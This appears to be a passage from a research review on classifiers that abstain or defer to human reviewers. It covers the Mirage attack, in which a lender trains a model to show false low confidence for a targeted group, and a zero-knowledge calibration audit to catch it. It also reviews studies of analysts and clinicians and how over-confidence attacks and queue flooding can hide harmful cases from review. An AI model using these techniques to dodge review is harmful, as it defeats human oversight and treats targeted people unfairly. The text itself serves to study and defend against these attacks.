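They analyse a simple case in detail. The feature $x$ is spread evenly between −2 and 2, and people above zero are qualified. The classifier abstains if the reported feature is within $T$ of zero, and otherwise accepts anyone above zero. Moving the feature by a distance $d$ costs $\gamma d^2$, so nobody moves it further than $K=1/\sqrt\gamma$.

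Suppose $K=1$ and each abstention gives the operator a loss of 0.3. Without abstention, unqualified people between −1 and 0 move up to zero and the classifier accepts them. They are a quarter of all people, so the operator's loss is 0.25. The best abstention threshold is $T=1$. The same people would then have to move by more than 1 to be accepted, which is not worth it. They don't move, the classifier abstains on them, and the loss falls to $0.3\times0.25=0.075$.

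When the classifier can abstain, qualified people whose true feature is between 0 and 1 have to raise their reported feature to 1 to avoid abstention. The average alteration per person is 0.125 with or without abstention, but only qualified people alter their features when the classifier can abstain.

Whether abstention deters unqualified people from altering their features depends on how easily they can do so. The table shows how abstention changes the average size of their alterations.

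| Largest worthwhile change, $K$ | Abstention costs less than 0.5 | Abstention costs 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 | They stop altering them | They alter them by a quarter less |
| 2 to 4 | Less up to about 2.8, more above that | Less up to about 2.3, more above that |
| Above 4 | The same or more | The same or more |

When manipulation takes little effort, the higher threshold makes people alter their inputs more instead of discouraging them. Manipulation is this easy for a malware author who can automatically generate and test disguised versions. In simulations, abstention also helped less as random noise in the labels increased.

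The result depends on keeping the classifier fixed. In the example with $K=1$, the operator could instead accept only people who report at least 1, and never abstain. Qualified people would move up to 1 and unqualified people would not, so the loss would be zero. Abstention is useful here because it partly corrects a classifier that ignores manipulation. The model also leaves out anyone who benefits from abstention itself, such as the attacker who floods the review queue.

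### Uncertainty added by the operator

The institution that runs the model can misuse abstention too. With Mirage, the attack in *Confidential Guardian*, a lender could put certain applicants through a lengthy review instead of refusing them openly. For applicants outside the chosen group, training is normal. For those inside it, training pulls the model's output towards

$$t(y)=\varepsilon+\frac{1-\varepsilon}{C}\ \text{ for the true class},\qquad t(\ell)=\frac{1-\varepsilon}{C}\ \text{ for each other class},$$

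where $C$ is the number of classes and $\varepsilon$ is a constant the lender chooses, not a perturbation budget. With two classes and $\varepsilon=0.2$, the target is 60% for the correct answer and 40% for the wrong one. The model still gives the right label, but with low confidence.

One test used loan data and targeted applicants under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a home improvement loan, about 2% of the total. Accuracy hardly changed, either overall (91.7% before the attack and 91.8% after) or within the group (93.6% and 93.7%). Although the model was more accurate for these applicants than for the average one, a lender with a confidence threshold of, say, 80% would send most of them to review, and an audit of accuracy would not detect the problem.

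The proposed check looks for this gap between confidence and accuracy. It uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let the lender prove a statement about its model without revealing the model:

1. The lender commits cryptographically to one model, so it cannot substitute another during the audit.
2. The auditor supplies a reference set of labelled cases.
3. The lender runs the model on each case and proves that the outputs come from the committed model.
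4. The protocol sorts the cases into bins by confidence and compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin.
5. The auditor learns only whether every bin is within the permitted error.

Checking each bin separately matters when the targeted group is small. In the loan test, Mirage raised the overall calibration error from 0.9% to 2.9%, which an auditor might overlook, but the error in the bin containing the targeted applicants was 11.4%. That bin also contained applicants about whom the model was genuinely unsure, which probably kept its error from being higher.

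The reference set has to include enough people from the targeted group. The attack became much harder to detect as the researchers removed members of that group from the set, and an auditor who does not know which group to suspect may not include enough of them. A lender can also make the attack harder to detect by choosing a larger $\varepsilon$, but this separates the group less clearly from other applicants.

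The time and communication the proof requires are another limit. For the loan model, it took 0.42 seconds and 2.8 megabytes of communication per case, so 1,000 cases would take about seven minutes. For a larger network that estimates age from photographs, it took 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes per image, or almost four days for 1,000 images.

A failed check does not prove bad intent, because models can be miscalibrated for other reasons. Many of the adversarially trained image classifiers discussed earlier were strongly under-confident on ordinary images and would probably fail a strict version of this test, even though their developers were trying to make them safer. The researchers therefore treat a failure as a reason to investigate further.

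A lender could also pass the check while treating a group unfairly, by leaving out the information that best predicts whether its members will repay. The model would then be less accurate for that group and report lower confidence to match, so it could still be perfectly calibrated. To detect this, the auditor would have to ask what information the lender could have used and whether people sent for review ever get a loan.

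## Evidence from human reviewers and deployed systems

Deferral reduces errors only if human reviewers get enough of the doubtful cases right. Most of the deferral studies above simulated the reviewers or assumed their accuracy. Interviews with real reviewers show what they find difficult, and experiments measure how they decide. An operator's records cover far more cases but often lack an independent check of who was right.

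### What security analysts report

Many security analysts work in a security operations centre (SOC), a team that monitors an organisation's networks and investigates alarms. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and interviewed 21, from seven SOCs. In the survey, 14 agreed that their monitoring tools often raise alarms when nothing has happened, and 2 disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts overwhelming. Five agreed that the tools often miss attacks, 6 disagreed and 9 were neutral, perhaps because analysts seldom learn of attacks their tools missed.

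The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate, and it does not mean that the tools are wrong 99% of the time, because analysts also count "benign triggers" as false positives. In a benign trigger, the tool correctly recognises what it was designed to recognise, but the organisation has a legitimate reason for the activity. For example, an alarm may flag outdated software that the organisation has to keep running. Alahmadi and colleagues attribute most of the 99% to benign triggers. Other false positives are plain false alarms. One customer sold a folding "drop table", and each sale set off an alarm for a database attack because "drop table" is also a database command.

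Many benign triggers are a form of task noise. For example, an approved security scan can produce the same network traffic as an intruder's scan. An analyst can tell the two scans apart by checking a list of approved scans, but analysts who dismiss such alarms every day may also dismiss an intruder who imitates the approved activity.

The two meanings of "false positive" may also explain a disagreement between studies. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, the SOC staff interviewed for *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) did not consider false positives a significant problem. That study also found that managers and analysts in the same field disagree about what is wrong, so findings may depend on whom researchers interview.

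Estimates of the workload vary even more. In the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, 45% of respondents received fewer than 5,000 alerts a day, while some in large enterprises received over 100,000. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of language models in security work, cites a median of roughly 100 alerts a day per organisation and notes that no standard benchmark exists. The studies may be counting different things, since a single alarm can combine many alerts from separate tools and an analyst may see only the alarm.

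These studies are better evidence of what analysts experience than of how often they are right. Senior managers helped choose the participants, and only 2 of the 20 survey respondents reported using tools based on machine learning. Most of the complaints therefore concern hand-written detection rules without uncertainty estimates. The interviews also show that reviewers respond to incentives. Analysts who monitor outside customers' networks described pressure to forward anything suspicious, because a missed attack can make them look incompetent or lead to a fine.

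### Analysts judging real alarms

Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, tested 12 full-time analysts on six cases from the analysts' own SOC. For each case, the analysts had to decide whether the alarm was real and explain why. They had 30 minutes for all six cases, with their usual tools and access rights but no AI assistance.

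| Case | Correct verdict | Analysts who were right | Right, with a valid explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled vulnerability scan | False alarm | 12 | 8 |
| Developers' network traffic | False alarm | 11 | 1 |
| Contact with an attacker's control server | Real | 9 | 5 |
| Windows connectivity check | False alarm | 9 | 2 |
| Repeated transmission over Wi-Fi | False alarm | 9 | 3 |
| Malicious PowerShell script | Real | 10 | 4 |

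The analysts were right in 60 of 72 cases (83%) and recognised the real attacks 19 times out of 24 (79%). In the earlier ransomware example, deferral was worthwhile only if the analyst caught over 96% of malware. There were only two real attacks, far too few to estimate a detection rate, but the result is a reason not to assume that reviewers are almost always right.

Even the answer key is uncertain. The paper's case list and main text treat the Windows connectivity check as a false alarm, but a footnote calls it a true one because that computer should never have produced such traffic. If the footnote is right, the analysts' overall accuracy falls to 75%, and they recognised only 22 of 36 real alarms.

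Most of the correct verdicts lacked a valid explanation. Some analysts repeated the name of the alarm or wrote that the security software had recognised the file as malicious. A reviewer who reasons this way adds no evidence, so their verdict will be wrong whenever the software's is. Several analysts said information was missing, although nearly everything they asked for was in the logs or the organisation's device database. A deferral rule relies on the reviewer having information the filter lacks. The analysts had access to such information, but many did not find or use it in the time available.

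Moosmann and colleagues do not claim that their results apply to other security operations centers. They also chose cases of varying difficulty, whereas a filter would send analysts the cases where its predictions were least certain.

### When the displayed confidence is wrong

Many systems show the reviewer the model's prediction along with its confidence. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested what happens when that confidence is too high or too low. The 126 participants chose which of three cities a photograph showed. They gave a first answer, saw the AI's suggestion with its confidence as a percentage, and gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average displayed confidence differed between three groups of 42.

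| Average displayed confidence | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy | Participants who noticed the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40.5% | 6.5 points | 29% |
| 70% (correct) | 57.0% | 11.9 points | – |
| 80% (too high) | 69.6% | 7.2 points | 26% |

Confidence that was ten points too high or too low removed about 40% of the benefit of the advice. Overstated confidence led people to accept more wrong suggestions, and understated confidence led them to reject more correct ones. Most participants in both groups thought the confidence was appropriate.

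In a second experiment with 126 people, the researchers told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback on every practice task. About three-quarters now recognised the problem, but they also trusted the AI's predictions less, even though the predictions were as accurate as before. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions from the overconfident AI but rejected more correct ones, and the final results did not improve. Warning analysts that someone may be manipulating the scores could have the same effect.

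The certainty an AI displays also affects how confident people are in their own decisions. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were more confident when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low, by a significant but small 0.2 to 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. Explaining the uncertainty changed neither their confidence nor how much they said they relied on the AI. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) explains how this influence could do harm. If people's confidence in themselves moves towards the AI's while their ability stays the same, they become worse at judging when to rely on themselves. An over-confidence attack might therefore make a reviewer less likely to re-examine the case.

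Explanations of the prediction itself may not correct this. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 37.0% of the time on their own and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. Adding an explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy. Although the researchers had told participants that the AI was about 76% accurate, their accuracy remained far below that, so many must have kept a wrong answer when the AI had the right one.

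None of these experiments measured reviewers while an attacker manipulated the uncertainty scores. Li, Yang and colleagues come closest, but they studied a shift of only ten points in average confidence. The attacks described earlier can move confidence much further, and some raise it only for wrong predictions. Those selective attacks would probably mislead people more than a general shift, because a high score would then be a sign of error.

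### Withholding uncertain predictions

A system can also hide a doubtful prediction and ask the person to decide alone. Simulations of deferral usually assume that people then decide as they would have without any AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians who treat acute respiratory failure.

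Each clinician judged nine written cases based on real patients. A patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, or none of them, and each condition has its own treatment. The first three cases came without AI. In the other six, one group saw the AI's prediction for every condition. The other group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of doubtful predictions. Clinicians in this group had to confirm beforehand that they understood the message did not mean the patient lacked the condition.

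The results below cover only the conditions for which the system would withhold its prediction, and the AI was wrong in nearly all of them.

| | Without AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatment (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatment (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding wrong predictions eliminated the extra unnecessary treatments, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they did unaided. They missed 42 of every 100, compared with 31 unaided, so a deferral rule based on their unaided decisions would underestimate how many they miss. The increase in missed treatments was statistically significant, but the drop in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% was not.

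Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, or may have thought more readily of the conditions still on the screen. Compared with working without AI, clinicians with no experience of such tools missed treatments 13 percentage points more often, and those with experience missed them 2 points more often. The comparison between the two groups was exploratory, and they also differed in age, sex and profession.

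The experiment also tested withholding under favourable conditions. The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide what to hide, so the system withheld every wrong prediction, and only about 11% of what it withheld was correct. A deployed system has to rely on its uncertainty score instead. In the earlier example of a malware filter that refers 100 files, 70 of the withheld predictions would be correct, and analysts would lose their benefit.

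Withholding some predictions can also change how people treat the rest. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) asked 455 people to make eight personal finance decisions. For one group, the AI gave no advice on two decisions in the middle. Everyone received advice on the last two, and the researchers counted how often people changed their answer to follow it.

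Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skill highest, 38.2% of those whose AI had always advised followed the advice, compared with 53.3% of those whose AI had sometimes abstained. Among the others, the shares were 73.4% and 68.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers' explanation is that confident people find it tiring to weigh every recommendation against their own judgement, and abstention gives them fewer to weigh.

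The AI abstained at random, although participants had read that it would advise when its input was likely to help. The confident group became more willing to follow an AI that was described as selective but wasn't. All the advice in the experiment was good, so following it did no harm. Wolczynski and colleagues' result suggests a risk for a filter under attack, because if abstention makes experts trust the remaining verdicts more, an attacker who lowers a file's uncertainty would also benefit from that trust.

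### Whether altered images mislead people

A human reviewer protects against adversarial examples only if the alteration does not mislead the reviewer too. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) altered photographs to fool ten neural networks at once, each fitted with a layer that imitates the blurring in the human eye. Each pixel could change by up to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255, four times the limit in many of the attacks described earlier, so the alterations were visible. The researchers then showed the images to 38 people for 63 or 71 milliseconds each.

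People had to choose between two options, such as cat and dog. Any noise makes a picture harder to recognise, so the control images had the same alteration flipped upside down. People made more mistakes on the altered images than on these controls. In another test, neither option was correct, and people chose the one the attack targeted more often than chance.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report effect sizes for what appears to be the same experiment, since the participant numbers match exactly, in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. The alteration raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval). In a version with cats and dogs and no time limit, people were wrong on 13.5% of altered images and 8.9% of control images. The researchers acknowledge that the alteration may simply have covered important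 parts of some pictures.

They also ran three experiments with smaller changes, of 2 to 16 on the same scale, and 389 to 396 participants each. Participants saw two altered versions of one photograph for as long as they liked and chose the one that looked more like a given object, such as a cat. They chose the version the networks favoured more often than chance, by 3 to 5 percentage points in one experiment and 5 to 7 in the other two. These results show that people are sensitive to the same patterns as the networks, but the task was to compare two nearly identical pictures, neither of which had to contain a cat. A content moderator has to decide what a single picture shows, and the original content usually determines the answer.

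People may be able to tell what mistake a machine will make. In one experiment in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018), the attack altered only 2% of each image's pixels, near the border. When asked which label the machine had given, 87% of participants did better than chance. Dujmović and colleagues, cited by Veerabadran and colleagues, object that such agreement between people and machines is weak and depends on which images the researchers choose.

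For photographs, a reviewer with enough time has an advantage over the classifier. The experiments allowed either a fraction of a second or unlimited time, so they do not show how much time is enough. They also have little bearing on malware, where an analyst examines logs and behaviour instead of the altered features.

### How to read operators' figures

Operators can count how many cases their systems escalate and how often reviewers overturn or approve the result. These counts are self-reported and, even when accurate, hard to interpret. In the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, one respondent said that 1 in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, and another said that 50 in 200 were legitimate. Neither figure shows how many real attacks the analysts dismissed.

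Suppose a platform sends 1,000 posts to reviewers and 50 of them are harmful. The table shows the approval rate in four invented situations.

| Situation | Posts reviewed | Approved | Harmful posts published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who make no mistakes | 1,000 | 95% | 0 |
| Reviewers who reject 5% at random | 1,000 | 95% | about 48 |
| Perfect reviewers, with 1,000 harmless posts added by an attacker | 2,000 | 97.5% | 0 |
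| Perfect reviewers, after an over-confidence attack on 30 harmful posts | 1,000 | 98% | 30 |

In the last situation, harmless posts replace 30 harmful ones in the queue. Careful and careless reviewers can have the same approval rate, and both kinds of attack raise it. An operator who sees the rate rise may conclude that the filter is too cautious and refer fewer posts, which would help an attacker who wants to avoid review.

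Approval rates for coding agents, which are AI programs that write and run code, have the same weakness. Many of these agents ask the user's permission before running a risky command. A user who approves nearly every request may be receiving only harmless ones, or may have stopped reading them. To tell the difference, an operator can add test cases with known answers to the queue or have a second person review a sample of requests without seeing the user's decisions.

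### Legal duties

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article sets no minimum accuracy for reviewers, so a system could offer all of these options to someone who seldom corrects its errors.

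Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, developers must guard against attacks, including corrupted training data and inputs designed to make the model err. The article also covers attempts by outsiders to alter a system's outputs or performance. This could include under-confidence attacks, which lower the model's confidence score but may leave its label correct.

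A 2026 amendment postponed these duties. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Many of the filters discussed here fall outside both groups. The Act exempts fraud detection from its rule on credit scoring, and its recitals do not count components used solely for cybersecurity as safety components of critical infrastructure.

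Anti-discrimination law can also affect the choice of deferral rule. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares withholding uncertain predictions with showing them under a yellow warning flag, and assesses both designs under UK law. Models are often less certain about groups that are rare in the training data. If the system withholds those predictions, their members face longer waits and more variable decisions than other applicants with similar creditworthiness. The paper argues that withholding predictions could therefore be unlawful discrimination under the Equality Act 2010, and that the flag is legally safer but carries some of the same risk.

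Sargeant and colleagues leave open whether the flag leads to better decisions. In their two case studies, loan defaults and reoffending, the reviewer has no more information about the future than the model has. They also assume that nobody has manipulated the uncertainty estimates. If a lender had trained its model to report high uncertainty for certain applicants, as in the Mirage attack, the flag would bring those applicants extra scrutiny.
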